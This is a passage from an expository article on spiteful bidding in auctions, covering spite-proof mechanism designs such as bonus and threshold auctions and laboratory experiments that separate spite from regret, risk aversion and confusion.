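If bidders know only the distributions of their rivals' values, the lowest average value among the rivals replaces w. With nine bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the benchmark is 80, and a spite weight of α = 0.5 guarantees revenue of 70. The guarantee can exceed the benchmark. If each of three bidders has a 1% chance of valuing the item at 100 and otherwise values it at 0, the second-highest value averages only 0.03, but the same spite weight guarantees revenue of 0.35.

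These figures are lower limits on revenue, and Chen and Micali do not predict that bidders will bid so little. When values are public, the limit rises sharply if each bidder also assumes that the others will avoid dominated bids. In the earlier example with values of 5 and 10 and α = 0.1, the bidder who values the item at 10 will bid at least about 9.5. Her rival can therefore bid up to that amount without risk, and even a tiny amount of spite is enough reason to do so. The seller then gets at least about 9.5. As α shrinks toward zero, this guarantee approaches 10, although the seller would get only 5 from two selfish bidders.

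### A bonus that removes the means of hurting a rival

Rules that resist spite must work for bidders whose motives the designer doesn't know. Chen and Micali describe a 2013 mechanism by Amos Fiat and co-authors that brings bids close to the truth, but only if the spite weights are extremely small, on the order of 1/n³ for n bidders.

Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, remove the limit on spite by adding a bonus to a first-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, but the seller also pays every bidder, whether she wins or loses, a bonus that depends only on her own bid. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bonus for a bid of b is b²/2.

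Suppose B bids his value. If A values the item at v and bids b, she wins with probability b, so her expected material payoff is

b(v − b) + b²/2 = bv − b²/2

This is largest at b = v, so the bonus leads her to bid her full value. The expression also equals her own expected payoff in a second-price auction against a truthful rival, so overbidding would cost her the same amount of money in both auctions.

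But in the new auction, A can't hurt B by overbidding. If B bids his value w and wins, he pays w for an item worth w to him and keeps his bonus of w²/2. If he loses, he still keeps the bonus. His payoff is w²/2 whatever A bids, so she can't change the spite term in her utility. Truthful bidding is therefore an equilibrium for any spite weights, including the negative weights of firms that own shares in each other. The same argument applies to bidders who dislike inequality and bidders who want to retaliate against a hostile rival.

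The bonus equals the average profit that a truthful bidder would make in a second-price auction, where a bidder with value v earns v²/2. Bartling and Netzer pay her this amount for certain and, in exchange, take the item's full value from her when she wins. They compare this to insurance. It protects her from the luck of facing a strong or weak rival, and the same protection stops a rival from hurting her on purpose. For n bidders and any distribution of values, the bonus for a bid of b is

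∫₀ᵇ F(t)^(n−1) dt

The seller expects to earn as much as in a second-price auction with selfish bidders. With two bidders and evenly spread values, the winner pays 2/3 on average and the two bonuses average 1/6 each, which leaves the seller 1/3. John Riley and William Samuelson had already described this format in 1981, under the name "Santa Claus auction", as a curious example of revenue equivalence. Bartling and Netzer recognized that it resists spite, and in their laboratory test, bids were on average close to the bidders' values.

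To set the bonus, the seller must know how the bidders' values are distributed, whereas a second-price auction requires no information about the bidders. Suppose the seller sets the bonus at b²/2, but high values are more common than the seller thinks, with F(w) = w². The bonus is then too large, and a selfish bidder facing a truthful rival would bid (2v + 1)/3. With a value of 0.4, she would bid 0.6.

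Truthful bidding is also no longer a dominant strategy. If B bids only half his value, a selfish A does best to bid two thirds of hers, up to a maximum of 1/2. Nobody can hurt a truthful rival, but B is now exposed to spite again because he would profit by winning, and A can take that profit from him by outbidding him.

The seller may even lose money on a particular sale. This can't happen when values are evenly spread, although the two bonuses use up the whole price if both bidders value the item at 1. If high values are rare, the bonuses for high bids must be larger, because a bidder with a high value could otherwise bid low and still expect to win. Suppose each of two bidders has a value of 1 with 90% probability, and values of 2 and 3 with 5% probability each. If both have a value of 3, the winner pays 3 but the bonuses add up to 3.70.

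A seller who cares only about revenue usually prefers to keep the overbidding, and Bartling and Netzer note that a seller who knew exactly how the bidders affect each other could earn more with an auction designed for them. Bartling and Netzer's auction suits a revenue-seeking seller better when the bidders own shares in one another, because they would bid below their values in a second-price auction and the bonus raises their bids back to those values.

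### Proof against costless spite

Aradhye and colleagues assume a milder form of spite but set a stricter test for truthful bidding. Their bidders have lexicographic spite, so they never give up any of their own payoff to hurt a rival. But truthful bidding must remain each bidder's best choice for every combination of values, as though the bidders could see them all. A truthful bidder must also never make a loss, and the seller may not pay the bidders.

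They prove that only one kind of rule passes, which they call a threshold mechanism. The seller fixes an order of bidders and a price for each, then offers the item to them in turn. The first to accept buys it at the price set for her, and if everyone refuses, the seller keeps it.

Such a rule resists costless spite. A bidder's price is fixed in advance, so no rival can raise it. Somebody earlier in the order could buy the item first to keep her from getting it, but unless he already wanted it at that price, he would pay more than it is worth to him.

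No other rule works for two bidders. Suppose A wins whether B bids low or high, but pays more when he bids high. If his value is low, he can bid high, still lose, and raise her price at no cost to himself. Her price therefore can't depend on his bid, and likewise his can't depend on hers. Now suppose each values the item at more than their fixed price. If either would lose by bidding truthfully but could win with a different bid, they would switch, because they would pay less than the item is worth to them. The size of their bids therefore can't decide who wins, so the same bidder must always have priority. If that bidder is A and her value is below her price, she must not be able to block B by changing her bid without buying the item, since blocking him that way would cost her nothing.

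With three or more bidders, a losing bidder might be able to move the item from one rival to another, hurting the first and helping the second. Lexicographic spite, as Aradhye and colleagues define it, excludes changes that help any rival, so it doesn't cover this case. But they show that every rule that passes their test also prevents this kind of harm.

Two impossibility results follow. A rule is anonymous if swapping two bidders' bids swaps their outcomes. A fixed order violates this even if all the prices are equal, so the only anonymous rule that passes is one that never sells. Efficiency here means that any winner has made the highest bid. A fixed order violates this too, since an early bidder may accept although a later one values the item more, so the only efficient rule that passes is also one that never sells. That rule counts as efficient because the definition places no condition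 on an unsold item. If efficiency required the item to go to the bidder who values it most, no rule would pass.

The anonymity result covers only rules that involve no chance. A seller could draw the order of offers by lot beforehand, which would give every bidder the same chance at each place in the order and still leave bidders no way to hurt each other without lowering their own payoffs. The conflict with efficiency is harder to avoid, because a random draw doesn't reveal who values the item most.

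How much the seller gives up depends on the number of bidders. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Aradhye and colleagues find that revenue is highest with a price of 1/2 for the last bidder in line, 5/8 for the one before, and higher for each earlier one. With two bidders, these prices earn about 0.39, more than the 0.33 from a second-price auction without a reserve among selfish bidders. With ten bidders, they earn 0.74, compared with 0.82 from the second-price auction. The loss disappears as the number of bidders grows, because somebody will almost certainly accept a price close to the highest possible value.

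If the seller cares about allocation instead of revenue, lower prices are better. With two bidders, the seller can offer the item to the first at 1/2 and give it to the second for free if the first refuses. The recipient then values the item at 0.625 on average, compared with 0.667 if it always went to the bidder who values it most. A fixed order is therefore not strictly efficient, but it loses only about 6% of the value in this case.

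When several items are for sale, bidders have new ways to harm rivals without losing anything themselves. Suppose A would gain nothing from either of two items at their fixed prices, and B would gain only from the second. A can buy the second out of spite and lose nothing. Aradhye and colleagues show that serving bidders in a fixed order still resists spite if the items are identical, each bidder values every additional item no more than the last, and each can buy as many as she likes at a fixed price per item. A bidder who misreports her values can then only leave more for the others or buy items that are not worth their price to her. Aradhye and colleagues do not give a full characterization for items that differ.

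### Why the two results are compatible

Bartling and Netzer's bonus auction treats all bidders alike, gives the item to the bidder who values it most and always sells. According to Aradhye and colleagues, no spite-proof rule can do all three. Their theorem doesn't apply to the bonus auction, partly because they allow money to flow only from bidders to the seller, and the bonus auction pays losers. They also require that a truthful bidder never makes a loss, so in their setting a loser must pay exactly zero. The bonus auction does meet the requirement about losses, since a truthful bidder always ends up with her bonus.

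The more important difference is in what bidders know. In the bonus auction, truthful bidding is best on average for a bidder who knows only the distribution of her rival's values, but not for one who can see his bid. If A values the item at 0.8 and knows B is bidding 0.5, she would cut her bid from 0.8 to just above 0.5, which raises her payoff from 0.32 to about 0.42. If B knew she was bidding 0.8, he would raise his losing bid to just below 0.8 to collect a larger bonus. Neither needs to be spiteful to do this, so the auction fails the stricter test even with selfish bidders.

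Allowing bonuses would not overcome the impossibility result. Suppose a designer started from a second-price auction with two bidders and tried to protect A with a bonus. If she can see B's bid, her bonus can't depend on her own bid, or she would change her bid to increase it, but it could depend on his. To make up for the harm he does by raising her price when he is losing, the bonus would have to rise by at least a dollar for every dollar he adds to his bid. But then, when he is sure to win, he could lower his bid and shrink her bonus at no cost to himself.

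Aradhye and colleagues defend lexicographic spite by arguing that shareholders will not usually accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. This argument is less convincing when the competitor's loss brings future profit, as in the oil companies' case, because shareholders may then see their own loss as an investment.

A threshold mechanism does not protect against spiteful bidders. Suppose A can buy at 5/8 and, if she refuses, B can buy at 1/2, which would gain him 1/8 on average. If A has α = 1, she will pay up to 1/8 more than the item is worth to her to keep it from him, so she buys whenever her value is above 1/2. If her value is 0.55 and his is 0.9, she buys at a loss of 0.075, whereas the bonus auction would have given the item to B.

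## Experiments that change the rival or what is known about her

In laboratory auctions, people tend to bid too much, even after dozens of rounds. The experimenter usually tells each participant her private value and pays the winner that value minus the price. In first-price auctions, most people bid more than a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would. Risk aversion could explain this, but it can't explain overbidding in second-price auctions. Nishimura and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which 58 to 67% of second-price bids exceeded the bidder's value.

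People overbid much less in English auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that overbidding disappeared there, according to Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007) in *Asymmetric information about rivals’ types in standard auctions*. A fixed spite weight does not predict this difference, since in Morgan and colleagues' equilibrium the last two bidders in an English auction go as high as they would in a sealed second-price auction.

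Confusion is the obvious alternative to spite as an explanation for overbidding. A bidder in an English auction who stays in after the price passes her value can see that she will lose money if her rival quits. In a sealed second-price auction, she may think that a higher bid improves her chances at no cost, because somebody else's bid sets the price. Experience corrects this mistake slowly because she rarely loses money from it. If she bids 5 points above her value against one rival whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, she overpays in only one auction in twenty, by 2.5 points on average, so the mistake costs her about an eighth of a point per auction.

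Unlike a confused bidder, a spiteful bidder has a reason to bid differently when she learns that her rival has a high value or is a computer. Several experiments have changed one of these conditions while keeping the rest of the auction the same.

### Telling bidders what their rivals' values are

Andreoni and colleagues recruited 80 students, 40 for first-price auctions and 40 for second-price auctions. In each of 30 rounds, groups of four bid in three auctions in a row. Each bidder kept the same value for all three, and values were spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the first auction, each bidder knew only her own value. In the second, the experimenters split the group into pairs and told each bidder her partner's value. In the third, everybody knew all four values. Nobody saw any results until the third auction was over.

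Information about a rival should not matter to a selfish bidder in a second-price auction. But a spiteful bidder who learns that a rival has a higher value can raise her bid to just below his, with little risk of winning.

Among bidders with the lower value in their pair, 14% overbid when values were hidden, and 32% did when they learned their partner's value. The share of higher-value bidders who overbid fell slightly, from 14% to 12%.

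The overbids also tended to be at levels that would hurt the rival most. When bidders overbid knowing that a rival had a higher value, 90% of their bids were no higher than the highest value they knew of, and 19% were exactly one point below it. One participant overbid in 70% of her auctions in this position, and 94% of those overbids were one point below the rival's value. Eight of the 40 participants never overbid in this position.

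In the third auction, only the bidder with the second-highest value was likely to set the price. Her bid rose by about 0.2 points for each extra point in the highest value. The two bidders below her responded at most half as much, and Andreoni and colleagues could not distinguish their response from zero. These two also sometimes overbid, which the researchers attribute to mistakes, because the two bidders' bids were unlikely to affect anybody.

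Practice reduced underbidding more than overbidding. With hidden values, 9% of bids were below value over the whole experiment, but only 2.5% were in the last ten rounds. The share of overbids was 14.5% over the whole experiment and 12% in the last ten rounds. When all values were public, about a quarter of bids were above value, and this share did not fall. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 second-price bidders said they had bid above their value, and 12 of them explained, without prompting, that they wanted to reduce the winner's earnings.

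The winners' average profit fell from about 20 points with hidden values to 13.5 with public values. About two thirds of this loss went to the seller through a higher price. The rest disappeared because the item went more often to a bidder who valued it less.

In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions* (Cooper and Fang, 2008), participants bid in pairs, and some received only a noisy signal of the rival's value. Large overbids were more common when a bidder believed that her rival's value was much higher than her own, as one would expect from spiteful bidders. Small and medium overbids were more common when she thought the two values were similar, and Cooper and Fang attribute these to a form of joy of winning. Spite could also lead to small overbids against a similar rival, since the small gap between the values leaves little room to overbid. But such a rival stands to make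 little profit, so a spiteful bidder has less reason to overbid.

### Retaliation when values are public

A high-value bidder can retaliate against a spiteful rival by bidding below his own value, so that the rival risks winning at a loss if she overbids. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011) looked for this response in two-bidder second-price and English auctions. In some of these auctions, each bidder knew the other's value.

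When values were public, the bidder with the lower value bid more than her own value about half the time. She overbid more than her rival did, and more often in second-price auctions than in English ones. The bidder with the higher value underbid, as the theory predicts. These patterns disappeared when values were hidden.

Their model also offers an explanation for the difference between the two formats that does not assume bidders are confused. Each bidder judges how hostile the other is by comparing the profit the other means to take away with the profit still available. Suppose A values the item at 40, B values it at 80, and A plans to stay in until 70. At the start, her plan would take 30 of the 40 points of profit he could hope for. When the price reaches 60, he can hope for only 20, so the same plan counts as twice as hostile. He becomes more willing to drop out and leave her with a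 loss, so she has to quit at a lower price than she would bid in a sealed auction.

Andreoni and colleagues found a hint of the same retaliation. Bidders with the highest value in their group bid below that value in 8% of second-price auctions when values were hidden and in 15% when all values were public. The researchers could not tell whether these bidders were defending themselves or making mistakes.

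The reciprocal model predicts truthful bids when values are hidden, yet people often overbid then too. Retaliation may explain part of the overbidding when bidders know a lot about each other, but something else must cause it when they don't.

### When the rival's bid leaks

Even a bidder who knows her rival's value has to guess his bid. If he bids below his value, she may win at a loss. In *Auctions and Leaks*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2017) removed this risk by showing some bidders their rival's bid.

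They recruited 192 students in Jena, half for first-price and half for second-price auctions, to play 36 rounds in changing pairs. Values were spread evenly between 20 and 120. Each member of a pair submitted a bid. In half of the rounds, one of them then saw the other's bid and could submit a new one, which counted with a probability of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. In a third of the rounds, both saw each other's bids and submitted new ones, and chance decided whose new bid would count. In the remaining rounds, neither saw the other's bid.

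Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 50 and sees that her rival has bid 90. She can't win without losing money, but any bid below 90 costs her nothing and sets the price he pays. The standard advice is to bid 50. A bid just below 90 makes him pay the most, and a bid of 0 gives him the item for free.

Fischer and colleagues classified each participant by which of these three responses was closest to her bids. They found that 53% were mostly truthful, 27% mostly spiteful and 20% mostly cooperative, meaning they helped the rival at the seller's expense. Of the 95 people who faced this choice at least twice, 27 responded the same way every time. The mix changed little over the experiment.

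The first-price auctions test whether these bids were deliberate, because a losing bid there has no effect on what the winner pays. People made these high losing bids almost only where they would hurt the winner. When first-price bidders saw a bid above their own value and chose to lose, fewer than 1% of them bid more than a point above their own value. In the second-price auctions with fixed roles, a quarter of the bids made in that situation were within a point of the leaked bid.

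This experiment can detect even a very weak dislike of the rival's profit. A bidder with α = 0.001 should bid just below the leaked bid, and so should one with lexicographic spite, who harms a rival only when it costs her nothing. The result therefore can't show how much people would pay to hurt a rival, only that most participants either declined to do so for free or didn't notice that they could.

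A bidder who expects a spiteful response to a leak should lower her first bid. If every second bidder were spiteful and the probability of a leak were 1/2, a risk-neutral first bidder should cut the part of her bid above 20 by a third. In the experiment, first bids stayed close to the bidders' values when leaks were possible but not certain. This may have cost first bidders little, since cooperative second bidders partly made up for the spiteful ones. But Fischer and colleagues found no sign that first bidders adjusted to second bidders' behavior.

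Leaks had no systematic effect on second-price revenue because the spiteful and cooperative bidders offset each other. Neither group would have been visible from average prices alone.

### Replacing the rival with a computer

Bartling and Netzer recruited 272 people in Zurich for 24 rounds of two-bidder auctions, with hidden values spread evenly between 1 and 100. Some played a second-price auction against another person, and others against a computer that reproduced the bids of an earlier human session. The computer's opponents knew where its bids came from. Each received the same values and faced the same rival bids as somebody in the human session, but could not reduce another person's payoff.

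Two more groups played the externality-robust auction, the first-price auction with bonuses in which overbidding can't reduce a truthful rival's expected profit. One group played against people and the other against a computer.

| Auction | Rival | Participants | Average overbid, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | person | 70 | 5.1 |
| Second-price | computer | 64 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust | person | 70 | −0.4 |
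| Externality-robust | computer | 68 | 0.1 |

Since the average value was about 50, people overbid by about 10% against each other and by about 4% against the computer. The 3.2-point difference depends on having a human rival and makes up 63% of the overbidding between people.

Spite is a better explanation for this part than a special pleasure in beating a person, regardless of what that person earns. Bidders who felt that pleasure should also have bid more against people than against computers in the externality-robust auction, but Bartling and Netzer found no such difference. The extra bids appeared only when the bidder could reduce another person's earnings.

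The remaining 1.9 points, or 37%, can't come from spite, because the computer earned nothing. Possible causes are confusion, a general pleasure in winning, and optimism about the gains from bidding high. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) presents a model based on such optimism.

Although the averages in the externality-robust auction were near zero, many individual bids were too high and many too low, and they varied more than in the second-price auction. Wrong guesses about the rival do more harm in the externality-robust auction, because truthful bidding is best there only if the rival bids truthfully too. The bidder who valued the item most won it in 89% of second-price auctions and 90% of externality-robust ones. The seller earned an average of 38 points in the second-price auction and 34 in the externality-robust one.

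Bartling and Netzer also gave participants a 12-item test of abstract reasoning. In the second-price auction against people, each additional correct answer was associated with about 1.7 points less overbidding. The link was much weaker against the computer, although that auction was no easier to understand, which suggests that confusion is not the whole explanation. Bartling and Netzer suggest that the test scores partly reflect social preferences, since other researchers have found that people with higher scores cooperate more. They also point out that underbids shrank over the 24 rounds but overbids did not.

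Andreoni and colleagues' results suggest a similar split, although they measured how often people overbid, not by how much. The share of lower-value bidders who overbid rose from 14% when values were hidden to 32% when they knew their partner's value and could hurt a rival more safely. That 18-point increase is a little over half of the 32%, and some of the original 14% may have overbid out of spite too.

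The theory gives a rough estimate of how strong the spite would have to be. If two bidders have the same spite weight α and their values are spread evenly up to 100, the average second-price overbid is about 50 × α/(1 + 2α) points. An overbid of 3.2 points corresponds to an α of about 0.07. Even if spite caused the whole 5.1 points, α would be only about 0.13. Individual spite weights probably differ widely from the average, since few of the Jena participants were consistently spiteful.

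### Taking from the rival means giving to the seller

In most auction experiments, nobody plays the seller, so a spiteful bidder who drives up the price takes money from another participant and returns it to the experimenter. Outside the laboratory, the money goes to a seller, whose gains the bidder might also resent. If she disliked the seller's income as much as her rival's profit, raising the price would give her no satisfaction, because the seller gains what the rival loses.

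In *Does the absence of human sellers bias bidding behavior in auction experiments?*, Bartling, Gesche and Netzer (2017) model and test how spite toward other bidders and the seller affects bidding in second-price auctions. In their model, bidders who are spiteful only toward other bidders overbid. If they are also spiteful toward the seller, they bid less and may even bid truthfully. Their experiment varied whether a participant received the auction revenue and whether the competing bidders were human.

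They found no systematic effect of a human seller on overbidding, so the usual laboratory practice of leaving out the seller does not seem to cause overbidding. The result also suggests that bidders don't treat everyone who might profit from the auction alike, although it could equally mean that they pay little attention to where the money goes.

### First-price auctions, where hurting a rival is risky

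A bidder in a first-price auction can hurt a rival only by outbidding him or by making him expect that she might. Spite and risk aversion lead to the same bids in these auctions when values are hidden, but experimenters can tell the two apart by making the values public.

In Andreoni and colleagues' first-price auctions, bidders with hidden values bid about 0.80 of their value, compared with the 0.75 predicted for selfish, risk-neutral bidders. Either risk aversion or a spite weight (α) of about 1/3 would explain this. When all four values are public, a selfish bidder with the highest value faces no risk and should bid just above the second-highest value, however risk-averse he is. But a runner-up with α = 1/3 would rather outbid him than let him win at that price. To prevent this, he would have to bid a quarter of the way from her value to his. The top two values were about 21 points apart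 on average, so this would have raised the price by about 5 points.

The average price was less than 2 points above the selfish prediction, which corresponds to a spite weight below 0.1. Only 8% of runners-up bid more than the item was worth to them. Risk aversion therefore seems to explain most first-price overbidding in this experiment. Many people who overbid in the second-price auctions may have been willing to hurt a rival only because it cost them almost nothing.

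Teubner, Adam and Riordan, researchers in Karlsruhe, compared human and computer rivals in first-price auctions in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding*. They had 120 people bid in 30 three-bidder auctions, with values from 11 to 110. Seventy-two bid against people and 48 against computers that repeated bids from the human sessions. The researchers measured heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises briefly with emotion, and obtained usable readings from 103 people.

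Bidding against people was more exciting than bidding against computers. When participants had values of 60 or more, their heart rate just before bidding was 3.9% above its resting level against people and 1.8% above it against computers. Their skin also responded more strongly to winning and losing against people. But average bids were nearly the same. For values of 60 or more, bids were about 0.5 units lower against computers, with a standard error of 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

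Teubner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people bid less against computers, because they find a difference of about 3 units when they hold heart rate constant. But the type of rival affects heart rate, so holding heart rate constant removes part of the effect they set out to measure. The 3-unit figure also applies only to people at their resting heart rate. Against human rivals, people with higher heart rates bid slightly less, by about 0.1 units for each percentage point, so there is no sign that excitement drove bids up. Against computers, heart rate and bids were unrelated.

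The small difference in average bids still limits how spiteful the participants could have been. Risk-neutral participants with α = 1 should have bid about 10 units more against people than against computers at these values, a difference the experiment would easily have detected. With α = 0.07, the weight implied by the Zurich experiment, the difference would be only about 1 unit, too small for the Karlsruhe researchers to distinguish from zero.

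## Is it spite? Individual measures and rival explanations

People overbid more when they can reduce another person's earnings, but this doesn't show that the people who overbid are the spiteful ones. Several researchers have tested this by measuring individuals' spite and comparing it with their bids.

### Harm that costs nothing

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave 48 students in Maastricht repeated chances to raise the price another bidder paid, at no cost to themselves. The students took part in 16 auctions in changing groups of three. In each auction, they made initial bids, learned the highest one, and then submitted final bids, which could not be lower than their initial ones. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. The losers could then buy an identical item at a fixed price that was always worth paying.

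A bidder who saw that the highest bid already exceeded the fixed price had no reason to outbid it. She could leave her own bid alone, or raise it to just below the highest bid and make the winner pay more. Retaliation could not explain her choice, because she never saw the second-highest initial bid and so could not tell whether anyone had pushed up a price on purpose.

In 383 of 768 cases, the bidder did not try to win. Kimbrough and Reiss scored these bids from 0, for leaving the bid unchanged, to 1, for raising it as far as possible without winning. Nearly 70% of the scores were at one extreme or the other. Neither the bidder's gender nor the amount of harm she could do made a significant difference to the score. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity to do harm, five did the maximum every time and six never did any.

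Kimbrough and Reiss classify 73.3% of the students as consistent because their scores showed no significant trend over the experiment. This test is weak, since each student provided only eight or nine scores on average and somebody who switched at random between 0 and 1 would usually pass. Of the 12 students whose behavior did change, 10 became more spiteful, which would be unexpected if the high bids were beginners' mistakes. The researchers were studying why people overpay in online auctions, and Kimbrough told Live Science, in *The Science of Spite Explained*, that the result on spite "was accidental".

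As in Fischer and colleagues' auctions with leaked bids, the students could do harm at no cost to themselves. The experiment can therefore show whether a student's α is positive, but not how large it is, so the all-or-nothing pattern does not mean that the spiteful students had strong feelings.

People do much less harm when they have to give something up to do it. In *Spite vs. risk*, Kirchkamp and Mill (2019) had 244 people in Jena choose six times how many points they and another participant would receive. In three of the choices, they could reduce the other person's points without losing any of their own, and in the other three they had to give some up. Only 18% ever reduced the other person's points, and only 12% did so when it meant losing some of their own. In Maastricht, by contrast, 39 of the 45 students raised the winner's price at least once. Raising a bid is normal in an auction,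 and some students may not have thought of it as hurting anyone.

### An auction that separates spite from risk aversion

In a first-price auction with hidden values, spite and risk aversion lead to the same bids. Kirchkamp and Mill therefore also used a second-price all-pay auction, in which two people bid for a prize, the higher bidder gets it, and both pay the lower bid. In this auction, the two motives move most bids in opposite directions. It resembles two firms losing money until one leaves the market.

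Suppose a bidder with value v raises her bid slightly. If her rival still wins, she pays more, but so does he, so each extra dollar costs her only 1 − α. If she now beats a rival with the same value, she gains the prize and denies him a profit of v − b. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

(1 − α) b′(v) (1 − F(v)) = [v + α(v − b(v))] f(v)

With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, a selfish bidder who values the prize at 50 bids about 19. If both bidders have α = 0.66, she bids about 62. Spite lowers bids only at the very top, where bids are far above values. A rival who wins there may lose money, so a spiteful bidder is more willing to let him win.

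A risk-averse bidder bids less than a selfish, risk-neutral one at every value, because a higher bid risks more of her money and she gets nothing for it if she loses.

In the experiment, 138 people played the all-pay auction and 106 played a first-price auction. In each of 15 rounds, they stated their bids for values of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. In the all-pay auction, the typical bid was above the selfish prediction at most values and below it at the highest ones. The spite model fitted best with α = 0.66, and it fitted significantly better than the selfish model. Adding risk aversion did not improve the fit at all.

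The low bids at the highest values are weak evidence for spite. The selfish equilibrium bid is 140 at a value of 90 and grows without limit as the value approaches 100, so almost any real bidder will bid less than that. The high bids at lower values are more informative because they count against risk aversion as the main cause, though a bidder who enjoys winning would also bid too much there.

Kirchkamp and Mill also checked whether the spiteful participants were the ones who overbid. They measured spite with the six allocation choices, a version of the Maastricht auction and a 17-item questionnaire. The two measures that involved real choices had a correlation of only 0.14, and the questionnaire was not significantly correlated with either, so they added the three scores together.

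In the all-pay auction, each extra unit on this combined scale was associated with 3.7 points more overbidding (standard error 1.7). People who chose safer lotteries in a separate task bid less. Both results match the theory, but gender probably made a larger difference than either measure, with men overbidding by 19 points less than women.

In the first-price auction, neither spite nor risk aversion predicted how much people overbid on average. Kirchkamp and Mill also found that bids rose more steeply with value among more risk-averse people, as the theory predicts, but less steeply among more spiteful people, contrary to the theory. The published version, *Spite vs. risk* (2021), focuses on the all-pay auction.

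### Spiteful people in other experiments

Flynn, Kah and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Vickrey auction vs BDM*, used a more familiar auction and found no sign that spiteful people overbid. They classified participants in Innsbruck by how they divided money between themselves and a stranger. The participants then bid for a lottery ticket that paid 12 euros or nothing with equal probability. Some bid against one other person in a second-price auction. The others bid against a randomly drawn price and bought the ticket at that price if their bid was higher. A selfish bidder should bid the same in both cases, while a spiteful one should bid more against a person.

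The spiteful participants bid 4.59 euros on average against a person and 6.43 against a random price, although spite should lead to higher bids against a person. But there were only 30 spiteful participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.90 euros or more, which is over half of a typical bid. The result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect of spite.

*Spite in Litigation* (Mill and Stäbler, 2023), a much larger study, measured both spite and competitive spending in the same 1,635 Americans, who played an online contest modelled on a lawsuit. Two players spent tokens to win a prize of 10, and a player's chance of winning depended on what both spent and on the strength of her case. Under the "American rule", each player paid her own costs, while under the "English rule", the loser paid for both.

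People who scored one standard deviation higher on a spite task, which let them destroy another player's earnings, spent 0.65 tokens more on average, compared with mean spending of 5.26 tokens. This is better evidence of a link than the auction experiments provide, because the sample is larger and a questionnaire gave a similar result. But the task score accounted for only 9% of the variation in spending.

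Even the less spiteful participants spent far more than theory predicts for two selfish players. Under the American rule, that prediction averages 1.7 tokens across the five case strengths in the experiment. The less spiteful half spent 4.24 and the more spiteful half 5.55, so most of the excess was common to both groups.

Some of the link may come from careless answers. Somebody who clicks at random will sometimes destroy another player's earnings, and will also spend a lot on weak cases. The gap between the two groups was largest for the weakest cases, whereas the theory predicts the largest gap when the two sides are evenly matched. However, a second wave with stricter attention checks gave similar results, which is evidence against this explanation. Mill and Stäbler also matched some participants with a computer, which should have removed any reason for spite. This had no clear effect,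 and they concluded that the manipulation was too weak.

### Joy of winning, regret and misunderstanding

A bidder who doesn't care what her rival earns can make the same high bids. Suppose winning gives her pleasure worth $5. In a second-price auction, her best bid is her value plus $5, whatever she knows about her rivals. Joy of winning alone therefore can't explain why bidders in the earlier experiments responded to their rivals' values. It also can't explain why overbidding disappears in English auctions, where the same bidder should stay in until the price is $5 above her value.

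Regret is harder to separate from spite. A bidder in a first-price auction may lose to a bid of 60 when the item was worth 80 to her, and wish she had bid 61. If she expects this regret, she will bid more. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2007), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, proposed this as an alternative to risk aversion, and Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2006), in *Regret in auctions*, also explained first-price overbidding by regret. According to Kirchkamp and Mill, Katuscak and co-authors failed to replicate Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay's finding with a large sample.

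In a first-price auction where losers learn the winning bid, a bidder who regrets missing a profit bids the same as a spiteful bidder if each dollar of missed profit hurts her as much as each dollar of a rival's profit hurts the spiteful bidder. The rival she would just beat has the same value as she does, so the profit she would miss by losing equals the profit he would make.

*The spite motive in third price auctions* (Mill, 2017) proved that spite and anticipated regret also lead to the same equilibrium bids when the winner pays the third-highest bid. Third-price auctions exist mainly in laboratories, where they are useful because risk aversion lowers bids in them. Participants in Kagel and Levin (1993) bid more than selfish, risk-neutral bidders would, which is evidence against risk aversion as the explanation. But *Anticipated Loser Regret in Third Price Auctions* (Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay)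 had already shown that regret predicts high bids in these auctions, so we can't use Kagel and Levin's result to distinguish regret from spite.

Second-price auctions can separate spite from regret. Bidding her value is a dominant strategy for a selfish bidder in these auctions, so she has no cause to regret it and regret gives her no reason to overbid. A computer opponent also helps, because a bidder can regret losing to a computer but has no reason to resent what it earns.

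Misunderstanding the rules should matter less as people gain experience. In the Jena all-pay auctions, overbidding fell by 0.4 points per round, or about 6 points over the experiment, which suggests that some of it was a mistake. Misunderstanding could also explain the overbidding that remained in Zurich when the rival was a computer.

### When the bidders are sellers

The strongest evidence against spite as a general explanation comes from an experiment in which the bidders were sellers. In a second-price procurement auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. A spiteful seller who expects to lose should ask for less than the item is worth to her, because a lower bid reduces what the winner receives. A seller who enjoys winning should also ask for less.

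Ehrhart and Ott (2019) found the opposite in *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*. In one version of their experiment, 36 people bid in groups of three. Each owned an item with a known value, such as 212 points, and kept that value if she didn't sell. Of the 36 bids, 21 were above the prediction for selfish bidders, 13 matched it and 2 were below. The average price was 236, compared with a prediction of 215 to 220.

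Ehrhart and Ott suggest that sellers aim for a profit and add a margin to their bids, without noticing that somebody else's bid sets the price. The high bids disappeared when the price fell step by step and sellers had to decide at each step whether to stay in. A seller making that decision can see that a small profit is better than none. John Bernard had found the same overbidding in sealed procurement auctions in 2006.

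The table shows how each motive should change bids, compared with those of a selfish, risk-neutral bidder. In the last column, bidders are sellers, so a higher bid is less aggressive.

| | First-price | Second-price | Third-price | Second-price, selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | higher | higher | higher | lower |
| Joy of winning | higher | higher | higher | lower |
| Regret at losing | higher | no change | higher | no change |
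| Risk aversion | higher | no change | lower | no change |
| Typical result | higher | higher | higher | higher |

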